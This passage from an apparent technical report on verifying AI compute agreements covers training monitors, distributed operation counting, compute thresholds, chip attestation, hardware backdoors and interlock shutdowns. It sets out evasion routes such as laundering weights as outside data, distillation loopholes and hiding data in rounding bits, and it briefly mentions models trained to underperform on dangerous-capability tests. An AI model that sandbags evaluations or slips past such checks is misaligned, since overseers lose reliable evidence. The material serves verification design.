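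Even the conclusion that a model was trained can be wrong. Kimpson included runs that went through all the steps of training but discarded every weight update. The monitor flagged every window, although the model had learned nothing. It was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time that the GPU spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm means that the work was undeclared, and such work may be harmless.

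### What false alarms mean for a blocker

A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent seems low, but its effect depends on how common violations are. Suppose an agreement bans all training on certain chips, and the monitor makes one decision per job with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. Out of 10,000 jobs:

| Forbidden jobs | Forbidden jobs flagged | Permitted jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
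|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 10 | 306 | 3 percent |
| 100 (1 percent) | 99 | 303 | 25 percent |
| 1,000 (10 percent) | 989 | 275 | 78 percent |

If 1 percent of jobs are forbidden, three out of four jobs the interlock stops would be permitted. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than 97 percent of flags were correct, but well over half of their runs were training. If violators disguise their work, the share of correct flags would fall below one in four. At the 42.6 percent detection rate for the hardest family, only 12 percent of flags would be correct when 1 percent of jobs are forbidden. If an agreement allows training up to a cap, most of the training the monitor flags may be legal.

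The published rate also applies to 30-second windows, not to whole jobs. An hour-long job has 120 windows. If errors were independent and the interlock stopped a job at the first flagged window, it would stop about 98 percent of permitted hour-long jobs.

Requiring the monitor to flag a job twice before stopping it can greatly reduce false alarms. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.0306 × 0.0306, or about 0.09 percent, while recall falls only to 97.8 percent. When 1 percent of jobs are forbidden, 91 percent of the stopped jobs would then be real violations. But if the same permitted jobs trigger false alarms every time, that share stays at 25 percent, the same as with one test.

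There are good reasons to expect the second kind of error. Kimpson applied a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier that was trained on their disguised recordings, and it misclassified every window of prompt reading as training. Repetition would not correct that. Kimpson's own monitor wrongly flagged 5 of 850 windows of text generation, each the first in its run. The windows in the continuous test also overlapped by four seconds, so one brief disturbance could affect several in a row.

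Evidence from a different kind of measurement is more likely to be independent. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer, which NVML can't measure, drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised runs, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. Still, checks based on two power sensors may both wrongly flag an unusual permitted job, whereas a memory check or a record of operations would probably fail for other reasons.

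One false alarm every 8.8 hours is manageable for a single GPU, but the same rate across 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. An interlock that followed this approach would respond to an alarm with a closer check, such as recomputing more of the job, and stop the work only if that check also failed.

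## Which rules can be checked, with a worked example of counting operations

A guarantee processor can check a licence without any information about the job the chip is running, but checking a cap on training requires operation counts from every chip that took part. The table covers seven rules, most of them from the 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues.

| Rule | Least information needed | Can one chip supply it? |
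|---|---|---|
| Valid licence | A signed licence and a reliable clock | Yes |
| Approved location | Response times to or from a trusted landmark | Yes, with the landmark's help |
| Maximum cluster size | Which devices can decrypt each other's data, and how much data can leave the group | No |
| Approved model only | A hash of the loaded weights, and evidence that the chip uses them | Only if the model fits on one chip |
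| No training | A record of whether the job changes the weights | Only if the update happens on the same chip |
| Cap on training operations | Counts from every contributing chip, and the origin of all outside data | No |
| Required evaluation before further training | The count so far, a hash of the current weights and a signed test result for those weights | No |

### Why one chip's records are not enough

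*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimates that a developer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations if the chips run at 34 percent of their peak speed. If that peak is 10^15 operations a second, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Each chip performs at most about 0.003 percent of the total, so its records look like those of a small, permitted job.

A ban on training has a similar problem, because one chip can calculate the changes to the weights and another can apply them. Neither chip's records then show a complete training step.

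Developers could declare what their chips do, but Petrie and Aarne give two examples of false declarations that would be hard to expose. A company with its own data centre could claim to use 80 percent of it for inference and 20 percent for training, while using all of it for one training run. It could also describe one long training run as several unrelated shorter ones.

To prove that it has trained no model above a limit, a company has to account for all its chips. In what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, the guarantee processors certify what each chip did, including time spent idle. The certified work and idle time have to add up to the full capacity of the company's data centres, and none of the work may belong to a forbidden run. The proof would be invalid if the company had an undeclared data centre.

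A limit on cluster size is easier to check, because the guarantee processors issue the keys for the encrypted links between chips. But two permitted clusters could work on the same model, so the rule also has to limit how much data leaves each cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that recent methods have made it more feasible to train large models on scattered hardware. He recommends thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power, backed by chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Counting operations can handle training split across clusters better than a size limit can, if the count is passed along with the data from one cluster to the next.

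### A count attached to the data

Petrie and Aarne's distributed counter does this. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data on its own accelerator. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a unique session ID for its accelerator and sets the count for that session to zero.
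3. While the accelerator works, the interlock adds the operations to this count.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Petrie and Aarne explain the separate counts with a small example. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

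| Event | With a single total | With separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The true total is 3,000. With a single total, A counts its own 2,000 operations twice, because they are also part of B's 3,000. The error grows quickly in real training, where chips exchange results constantly. If two chips with equal totals swapped results 30 times and each added the other's total every time, their totals would be more than 500 million times too high.

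Separate counts avoid counting the same work twice because A can identify B's entry for A as work already in A's own log. If A then performs another 500 operations and sends B a new result, B replaces 2,000 with 2,500. The entries stay separate until someone needs the total. Data that leaves the cluster carries a signed certificate with the detailed log, so a developer can later combine several files without double counting.

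The log may overstate how much work influenced the data, because it counts all the work that could have. If a chip is used for a week to answer users' questions and then joins a training run without a restart, that week's operations count towards the run. Overcounting is safer than undercounting when enforcing a cap, but developers would have to restart chips between jobs to keep unrelated work from using up their allowance.

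Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can count its own accelerator's operations, and they suggest doing so from performance counters, kernel code or power draw. Power draw alone is too imprecise, and Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters during confidential computing. That leaves counting from the kernel code, which works only if the chip runs the code as written. An interlock in a NIC also can't attach a log to data that GPUs exchange over NVLink. It would have to treat all the GPUs in a rack as a single source and get their operation counts some other way.

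### The margin for streamed data and the size of the log

The end of a long message can depend on operations missing from the log, because the interlock sends the log first and the accelerator may keep calculating while the data is still leaving. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add a margin to the sender's count. If the count is 2,000 and the margin is 50, the log lists 2,050, and the interlock stops the message if the accelerator reaches 2,050 before the message has been fully sent. The interlock also holds back incoming data until then, so that work from other chips can't affect the message without being logged.

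The margin doesn't build up over many messages, because recipients keep the highest count instead of adding the counts. Even if each chip's margin covered a full second of work at 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips would overstate the total by at most 10^20 operations, a millionth of a 10^26 cap.

Each source takes up 28 bytes in the log, 16 for the session ID and 12 for the count. A million accelerators therefore need 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Each entry for outside data takes up 44 bytes, 32 for a hash and 12 for the amount of data, so a million such entries would take up about 44 megabytes.

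Petrie and Aarne consider a 30-megabyte log insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is true for large transfers, but not if a chip sends many short messages. At 1,000 messages a second, it would also send 28 gigabytes of log every second, more than a quarter of what a 100-gigabyte-a-second NIC can carry. For such cases, Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts of whole groups.

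Restarts also lengthen the log, since each restarted chip begins a new session. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions. If Meta had restarted all 16,000 chips each time, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million sessions and 209 megabytes. This is still manageable, but long runs would need a way to merge old sessions while recording which ones were merged.

### Work hidden in outside data

The count is correct only if the interlocks can trace where all the data came from. A developer could train a model to just below the cap, save the weights on an ordinary disk, restart the chips, and then load the same weights while declaring them as new training data. The logs would start at zero, and the developer could train the model for another 10^26 operations.

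To prevent this, the interlock would hash all data that arrives without a log and record the hash and the amount of data. Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to make the data acceptable. One is an audit, in which an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. The guarantee processor later compares the hash in the statement with the hash in the log.

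The other remedy is an enforced delay. The interlock accepts data only if its hash has been on a public blockchain for a set time, or if an auditor confirms having seen the hash that long ago. Nobody has to examine the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer who wants to reach 10^27 needs ten runs and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, or 27 months of waiting, but the runs also take time. If each took 90 days, the whole project would last almost five years.

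The delay slows cheating but doesn't prevent it, and honest developers would also have to register new data three months before using it. An audit avoids the wait, but the auditor has to tell human writing from a model's output, and large training sets contain far too much text to read in full.

Cheaters could also train one model in several clusters at once and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think that delaying this data by seconds might be enough to prevent this, because chips in ordinary training constantly wait for each other's results. The interlock could impose the delay itself by storing the data, although three seconds of traffic at 100 gigabytes a second would fill 300 gigabytes of memory. The distributed methods that Rahman examines weaken this defence, because a delay of a few seconds barely slows training if clusters exchange results only every few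 minutes.

Neither remedy suits a chatbot, which has to read each user's message immediately. Petrie and Aarne would therefore allow small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. The right amount is hard to choose. An allowance of 100 gigabytes per run would keep out the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 terabytes. But at about four bytes per token, it would admit 25 billion tokens of text, and a developer could use text written by a stronger model to improve a weaker one considerably.

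Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, makes the choice even harder. If a model practises programming, ordinary processors may run its programs and return the results. These results are outside data, but no person wrote them, and training can't wait three months for them. The developer would have to run the programs on monitored hardware or use up the allowance.

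### What counts towards legal thresholds

Governments already use operation counts in law, but to trigger duties rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer's duties then include notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

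From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 in the United States set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. An interlock could have counted the operations, but somebody would have had to examine the data to decide which threshold applied.

The European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines how to calculate the European figure. Developers can multiply the number of chips by the time used, the peak speed and the average utilisation. For some large language models they can also use a shortcut:

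operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the same as in the earlier example of a neural-network layer. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Estimates may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them in enforcement.

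The figure from an interlock's log would often differ from the figure under the guidelines for the same model, because the log includes any work that could have influenced the data, while the guidelines include or exclude work based on its purpose.

| Work | In the Commission's total? | In the interlock's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes | Partly, because some discarded work can be missing |
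| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes | Yes, if the weights arrive with their log |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from | No | Yes, if its output arrives with its log |
| Training a reward model, which scores the model's attempts | No | Yes, if the scores arrive with their log |
| Evaluations of the model | No | Yes, if they run on the same chips without a restart |
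| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |

The log can undercount operations when samples are discarded. Suppose 100 chips each write one solution to a problem and check it themselves, and only the ten with the best solutions send theirs on for training. The logs of the other 90 chips never reach the trained model. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this possible gap. The Commission uses almost the same example and counts all 100 samples, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. If one chip wrote all 100, the log would include the failures too, unless the operator restarted the chip before the successful attempt.

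The difference is largest for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A company might train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never release it, then spend 10^24 operations generating text with it and 5 × 10^24 training a small model on that text. Under the guidelines, the small model's total is 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold. The interlock would log about 2.06 × 10^26 operations for all three steps.

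*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes this route and notes that it depends on whether regulators also check for unreleased models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything the developer spends upstream of the final system. It criticises exclusions recommended by both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and calls the distillation loophole in the Forum's rules the most serious.

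Counting everything upstream is also difficult because public websites contain text written by language models. It would mean adding part of those models' training operations to the total for every new model trained on web text. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to recognise it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) traces contributing calculations back through earlier models but stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. An interlock can't determine whether a change is significant, so an auditor would have to decide.

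The broader count is probably better for a cap, since it is harder to evade by renaming the work. But the parties couldn't copy the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 from existing law unchanged, because the same number would be a stricter limit under the interlock's method.

### How well operations measure capability

Even an exact count of operations is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that the operations used in the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed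 to changing it.

Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They also find that the link between initial training and capability has weakened. Developers increasingly improve finished models with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and let models reason at length before answering.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text after initial training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they appeared almost three years apart. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. A distributed counter can include the later training, but the computation for reasoning happens when someone uses the model.

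Adding the computation used to answer a question to a model's training total would hardly change the total. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning from a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^17 operations, or one 500-millionth of a 10^26 cap. An agreement would therefore need a separate limit for use, such as a maximum number of operations per answer. The interlock could count these operations too, but a user could stay under the limit by splitting a long task into many short requests.

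Developers can also split the model. Petrie and colleagues consider a system of several networks, each trained separately and below the cap, with a router that sends each question to the most suitable one. The networks exchange hardly any data during training, so the interlocks cannot easily detect that they belong together. Using smaller networks probably limits the capability of the whole system. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting the cap low enough to account for splitting and having regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

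OpenAI has proposed perplexity, the measure behind its published figures, as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. A guarantee processor could have the accelerator run the model on an agreed text and calculate the score. The score would account for more efficient training methods, but it misses improvements from later training. It also depends partly on how a developer divides text into tokens, which makes comparisons between companies difficult.

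### Dangerous capabilities and harmful purposes

A rule could instead require a test of the ability the parties are worried about, such as how well a model helps design a pathogen. The guarantee processors would pause training at agreed operation counts until they received a signed result for the current weights. Petrie and colleagues describe how a protected device could run such a test without showing the weights to the examiner or the questions to the developer. Researchers have built a prototype with existing confidential computing.

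The signature proves that this model got this score, but the score may understate what the model can do, because a developer can train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but Petrie and colleagues still say that designing tests to withstand such deception is a very difficult open problem. A record of the training might reveal the deception, but it is hard to check the record without exposing the developer's methods. The parties would also need to agree in advance on a list of dangerous capabilities, which would probably be incomplete.

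Purpose is harder to check than capability because it may leave no trace in the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The system's owner might run the search to repair the flaws, or an attacker might run it to exploit them, but the weights, the operations and even the answers could be identical. To tell the two apart, investigators need information from outside the chip, such as who ordered the search and what they did with the results.

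## What cannot be checked when the chip is secret or too complex to audit

An interlock that works perfectly can still produce wrong records if the accelerator does work that isn't in its instructions or gives false readings. Secrecy and complexity both make it hard for inspectors to rule this out by examining the accelerator, and they need different remedies.

A chip is secret when its maker withholds the circuit design, the firmware's source code or the encoding of the machine instructions, so outsiders have to infer what each part does. The maker could end the secrecy by publishing everything. A chip is too complex to audit if an auditor couldn't show that it has no exploitable flaws and no hidden functions, even after full publication.

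A hardware backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately built into a chip. For example, a circuit could stay idle until a particular 128-bit number appears in the data, and then stop the operation counter. There are about 3 × 10^38 128-bit numbers, and a tester who tried a billion billion every second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. Testing can't rule out such a backdoor, so an auditor has to find the circuit in the design or the silicon.

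*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that an agreement between states has to account for backdoors, because states have the means to plant them, though most security work can ignore this threat. Inspectors would need confidence in every company along the supply chain, including the designer, the factory and the memory maker.

### What Nvidia keeps closed

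*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the open and closed parts of confidential computing on an H100. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but not the source code of the CUDA software through which applications use the GPU or the firmware of the GPU's internal security processors.

Those processors appear in Nvidia's diagrams, but their exact functions are largely undocumented. Gu and colleagues inferred them by intercepting messages between the drivers and the GPU and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia engineers said one processor was responsible for attestation, but the patents describe a different processor doing it. The researchers could not determine which account is right.

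Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's registers, the small storage slots through which software controls a device. The H100 has room for about 4.2 million of them. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent returned zero when the host tried to read them, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia does not publicly document what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether the readable ones are a risk. A zero could mean that a register is protected or that it does not exist.

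The same study illustrates the problem of complexity as well as secrecy. Nvidia added its protections to older software, and data now travels between CPU and GPU by six routes with different formats. The researchers found at least a minor exposure on five of them. On one route, the host can read and change the pointers that mark the next command in a queue, which might let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could find these weaknesses because Nvidia publishes the code of the drivers involved. The sixth route carries the CUDA kernels and the users' data, which an interlock would most need to interpret, but its software is closed, so they marked its security as unknown.

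Such an audit also goes out of date. The driver code suggests that on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, a different processor can handle part of the start-up. Outsiders would have to repeat at least some of the audit for each new chip.

### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation may seem to make up for closed firmware. On the H100 it works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and certifies the matching public key.
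2. At start-up, the GPU checks the signatures on its firmware. It then derives a second secret key from the burned-in secret and measurements of the firmware.
3. With this second key it signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. The user's software checks the certificates, downloads the expected hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the report.

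Matching hashes show that a genuine Nvidia GPU has loaded firmware that Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does. If Nvidia released firmware that reported only half of the operations, its signature would be valid, the expected hashes would be computed from the undercounting firmware, and every check would pass.

Published source code can partly close this gap. An auditor can compile it and check whether the result has the same hash as the firmware on the device. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the Greek security company CENSUS, tried this on a Google Cloud machine with Intel CPUs and an H100. The check worked for the Intel component that signs the CPU's attestation reports, but Intel offered no way to reproduce the module that isolates the protected virtual machine. Google provided a tool for checking its own start-up firmware,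 but no source code. Users therefore have to trust both companies about what this code does.

CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's reports, so Intel could alter a report and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, which may satisfy a cloud customer. But a state that relies on such reports in a treaty also has to consider whether a rival government could order Intel to do it.

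The GPU's attestation report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A compromised driver could interfere with the exchange of encryption keys, so the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. Neither report measures the circuits, so a hardware backdoor would not change any of the hashes.

### The accelerator as a black box

Petrie and Aarne argue that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, but they acknowledge that checks become difficult if hidden data inside the accelerator influences its results. Whether this approach works depends on what the inspectors want to know.

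| Claim about the accelerator | Can an interlock establish it from outside? |
|---|---|
| Its declared results are correct | Yes, by recomputing random samples, if the chip commits to its results first |
| It sends data only to approved chips | Yes, on links that the interlocks encrypt |
| It does no undeclared work | No |
| It keeps nothing from earlier jobs | Only in part, because some memory survives a restart |
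| Its own counters are accurate | No, although the interlock can calculate the declared operations itself |

The distributed counter relies on a restart to erase each accelerator's memory. A restart clears HBM, which loses its contents without power, but it does not clear permanent memory. The H100 can keep its confidential-computing setting in a small permanent memory chip attached to the GPU, and a maker who wanted to cheat could add a larger one. With 20 gigabytes of hidden storage, an accelerator could keep a model with 10 billion weights through every restart, and the log would record all further training as a new run.

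The best argument for the black-box approach is that secret work is of little use until its results leave the chip through the interlock, but the interlock may not recognise them. In the earlier example of a neural-network layer, the accelerator returns a matrix with 10 million entries, and the checker has to tolerate small rounding differences. If the accelerator could freely choose the last bit of every entry, each matrix could carry 1.25 megabytes of hidden data. About 2.6 million matrices would be enough to smuggle out a 3.2-terabyte model.

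A statistical test would probably notice if half of the last bits were wrong, so a careful cheater would have to use fewer of them and take longer. Requiring exact matches would close this channel but restrict developers' choice of kernels.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less optimistic about outside observation than Petrie and Aarne. They write that it leaves room for evasion and imprecision because inspectors have to infer what the chip does, whereas on-chip security features can record its code and data directly. One open problem they list is how to use the traffic between accelerators to show that a cluster ran only the declared work. But they also think on-chip features are the hardest to secure, because designers have to trade security against the accelerator's speed and release date.

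### How much hidden work physical limits allow

If an interlock can't exclude undeclared work, the next best thing is to limit it. Every operation takes energy, time and memory, and inspectors can measure or restrict all three to some extent.

Power gives the tightest published limit on hidden work. Under the best conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, hidden work could still use up to 5.9 percent of an A100's capacity. That small share becomes a large amount of computation across a country's whole stock of chips. If the same limit applied to 100,000 H100s, each running at 10^15 operations a second, the hidden work could total 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, almost twice the cap in the earlier example.

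To train one large model, however, the chips would have to combine their hidden work over the links between racks, which the interlocks control. The cheater would have to fit the exchange into a channel such as the rounding errors. Power limits and traffic control are therefore much stronger together than either is alone, but traffic control does not protect against work that fits in one rack.

Timing helps if the declared work keeps the chip fully occupied, but inspectors have to know how fast that work could run. If a developer declared the slow version of the job in *SLAI T-Rex* and secretly ran the improved one, which was almost three times as efficient, they would have about two-thirds of the time left for other work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed of a job as another open problem.

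Inspectors can limit the memory available to a hidden job by filling some of it with data. Monfared and colleagues' test for idle chips uses 60 gigabytes of random data. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would leave a hidden job at most 20.

All three limits also depend on knowing the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that a hidden operation takes at least 0.51 picojoules, a figure they estimated for a commercial chip. A rival state could build an accelerator with an undisclosed circuit that needs less energy, or with more memory than the state declares. The 5.9 percent limit also requires an accurate clock speed reading, which normally comes from the chip itself, so inspectors would have to trust part of the chip they are checking.

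*How to Catch a GPU* calls it an open question whether outside measurements can cover every accelerator without built-in security. Where doubts remain, it proposes turning the hardware off and continuing to verify that it is off. Checking that a chip is off is easier than checking what a running chip computes, but the owner can't use the chip.

### Making the checking processor trustworthy

Leading accelerators are unlikely to become fully auditable soon, so flexHEG relies on a separate guarantee processor that is small enough to examine. Several methods could increase trust in that processor, and some could also apply to the accelerator.

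| Method | Problem it addresses | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to an auditor | Secrecy | The auditor, and the factory that builds the chip |
| Open checking processor | Secrecy, and complexity if the design is small | The factory, and the readings the processor receives |
| Programmable logic | Backdoors added during manufacture | The blank chip and the software that configures it |
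| Voting between processors | A backdoor from one maker | That most makers are honest, and that their shared code is sound |
| Imaging of random chips | Differences between the design and the product | The imaging method, and the design itself |
| Formal verification | Complexity in small parts | The written requirements and the physical chip |

A maker could disclose the chip's design to an auditor and still keep its trade secrets from the public. Baker and colleagues add that the maker might transfer the right to approve firmware to the inspectors, so that the chip would run only code they had accepted. Disclosure reassures only those who trust the auditor, and two rival states may not find one they both accept. It also doesn't make a large chip easier to audit.

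An open processor avoids this problem because each state can appoint its own auditors. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. A root of trust is the small processor that a device relies on to check its other components. Caliptra is a similar open design for data-centre chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites both. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a suitable guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design.

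Open processors are far slower than AI chips. To repeat 1/192 of an H100's work, the guarantee processor would have to perform about 5 × 10^12 operations a second, which is 5,000 times as many as a simple processor performs at one operation per cycle and a billion cycles a second. The designers would therefore have to add many arithmetic circuits. If these were identical, auditors could probably examine one and check that the rest match it, but the chip would still be much larger than a root of trust. A slower processor would be easier to audit but could recompute fewer results.

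Programmable logic makes it harder to plant a backdoor at the factory. The customer configures the circuits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory doesn't know which part of the chip will later compare two hashes or count operations. Petrie and Aarne note that users can also load different configurations that do the same job, which would make many backdoors impractical. They add that the chip's regular structure may be easier to inspect.

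Voting among three processors from different makers protects against a single dishonest maker. Suppose each maker has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised, enough to win the vote, is 2.8 percent. But all three processors would run the same checking code, so a mistake in that code would give all three the same wrong answer. Voting also protects only the decision. If all three processors can read the model's weights, a single compromised processor can leak the weights without the agreement of the other two.

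Imaging tests whether the factory built the published design. The number of chips inspectors need to scan depends on the attack. If someone changed the design before production, every chip contains the backdoor, and one scan is enough if the inspectors recognise the change. If someone replaced only some of the processors, the inspectors have to find an altered one. In Shavit's example, a forbidden training run took at least 1,600 of 100,000 chips. If each of those had an altered guarantee processor, about 190 random scans would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one processor were altered, 1,000 scans would give only a 1 percent chance of finding it.

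Recognising the change is harder. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how to compare a scanned chip with the code that describes its design. They also point out that employees could become whistleblowers, a safeguard that needs no new technology. A person with manufacturing experience told them that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. This safeguard is weaker if a government controls the factory and can choose who works on the change.

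Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets written requirements. It can cover all possible inputs, including the 128-bit trigger that no tester could find, but it is practical only for fairly small parts. The proof also holds only for those requirements and the model of the chip it uses, so it may not cover an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage, for example. Petrie and Aarne report that the security code on Nvidia's internal processors appears to be formally verified. This should reduce mistakes, but outsiders can't repeat the proof without seeing the code.

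### Three kinds of distrust

How much these methods matter depends on who distrusts whom. If a national regulator trusts the chip's maker and only suspects the company using the chips, secrecy is a minor problem. The regulator can rely on attestation and on the chip's own counters, as long as the user can't tamper with them. Baker and colleagues note that the regulator would then not need power sensors to estimate how much computation took place.

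Even an honest maker can build a chip with exploitable flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and trusted start-up. They also cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Makers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but a flaw in the circuits may require replacing the chips. A separate interlock helps because it is much cheaper to replace than the accelerator.

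The problem is much harder if a rival state controls the maker, as when American inspectors check accelerators that China designed and produced. The maker's signatures and counters then come from the party under inspection, so they aren't independent evidence. Inspectors can still recompute results, control traffic between chips and measure power with their own equipment. These methods may be enough to verify a cap on very large training runs, which need many chips to exchange data. They can't verify a ban on small jobs, because one chip's unexplained capacity may be enough for a violation. To verify such a ban, inspectors would need access to the chip's design or would have to insist that the chips stay off.

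*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. But it warns that both sides could need years of collaboration before they trust the computers used to test a rival's results.

The accelerator's owner may also distrust the interlock, which is as hard for the owner to audit as the accelerator is for the inspectors. The owner may fear a remote shutdown, and an interlock that encrypts traffic and reads memory also has access to the owner's most valuable secrets.

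A dishonest supplier could alter the random number generator so that it produces only 2^40 different encryption keys. The keys would look random in any ordinary test, but someone who knew about the change and had tapped the network cable could try all of them in about 18 minutes at a billion attempts a second. The owner could supply part of the random input, but this would help only if an audit confirmed that the processor uses it.

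The owner therefore has as much reason as the inspectors to want an open design and imaging. Petrie and Aarne also mention delivering licences through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, so that nothing gets out. Diodes protect this route, but not the encrypted traffic that the interlock sends to other chips. The owner has to trust the processor that generates the keys for that traffic. One solution is for both sides to choose processors at random from the same delivery, scan some with their own equipment and install the rest.

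## How an interlock stops computation without damaging the chip

An interlock can stop a job by cutting off the chip's instructions, its data, its keys or its licence. It can also slow the job down without stopping it. All five methods leave the chip intact, but they differ in how soon they act and how much work the developer has to repeat.

| Method | When it acts | What the developer loses | How work resumes |
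|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to load a kernel | Before the kernel starts | Waiting time | The host sends a permitted kernel, or the check passes |
| Hold back network data | At the next exchange between racks | Waiting time, or all work since the last checkpoint if the job times out | The interlock releases the data |
| Withhold a decryption key | At once for new connections and stored files | The same as for network data | The guarantee processor supplies the key |
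| Let an operating licence expire | When the allowance runs out, often after days or months | Little if the developer saves a checkpoint first | The owner loads a new licence |
| Slow the chip | Almost at once | Time only | The guarantee processor restores full speed |

Refusing a kernel is the most precise method. The chip keeps the model and intermediate results in its memory, so the host can send a different kernel and carry on. However, a kernel that is already running runs to the end, which may take a while if it does the work of hundreds of ordinary launches. The interlock also has to sit between the host and the chip or inside the chip.

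An interlock in the NIC can hold back network data instead. The accelerator keeps computing until it needs results from another rack. In the Ascend training run described earlier, one step took a little over a minute, so a blocked chip would usually go idle within about that time. A job that fits in one rack would not stop.

A guarantee processor can immediately cut its chip off from the network by erasing the session keys it holds. If the other processors no longer trust it to erase them, every chip that sends data to the blocked chip has to switch to a new session key. Keys can also protect weights stored on disk, and withholding such a key makes the model unusable but leaves it intact. Erasing the only copy of the key would destroy the model too, so a block that erases the key is reversible only if there is a backup.

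### Operating licences

The owner of a chip controls what reaches it, so they can block a signal that tells it to stop. With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless a new licence arrives, which is why Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

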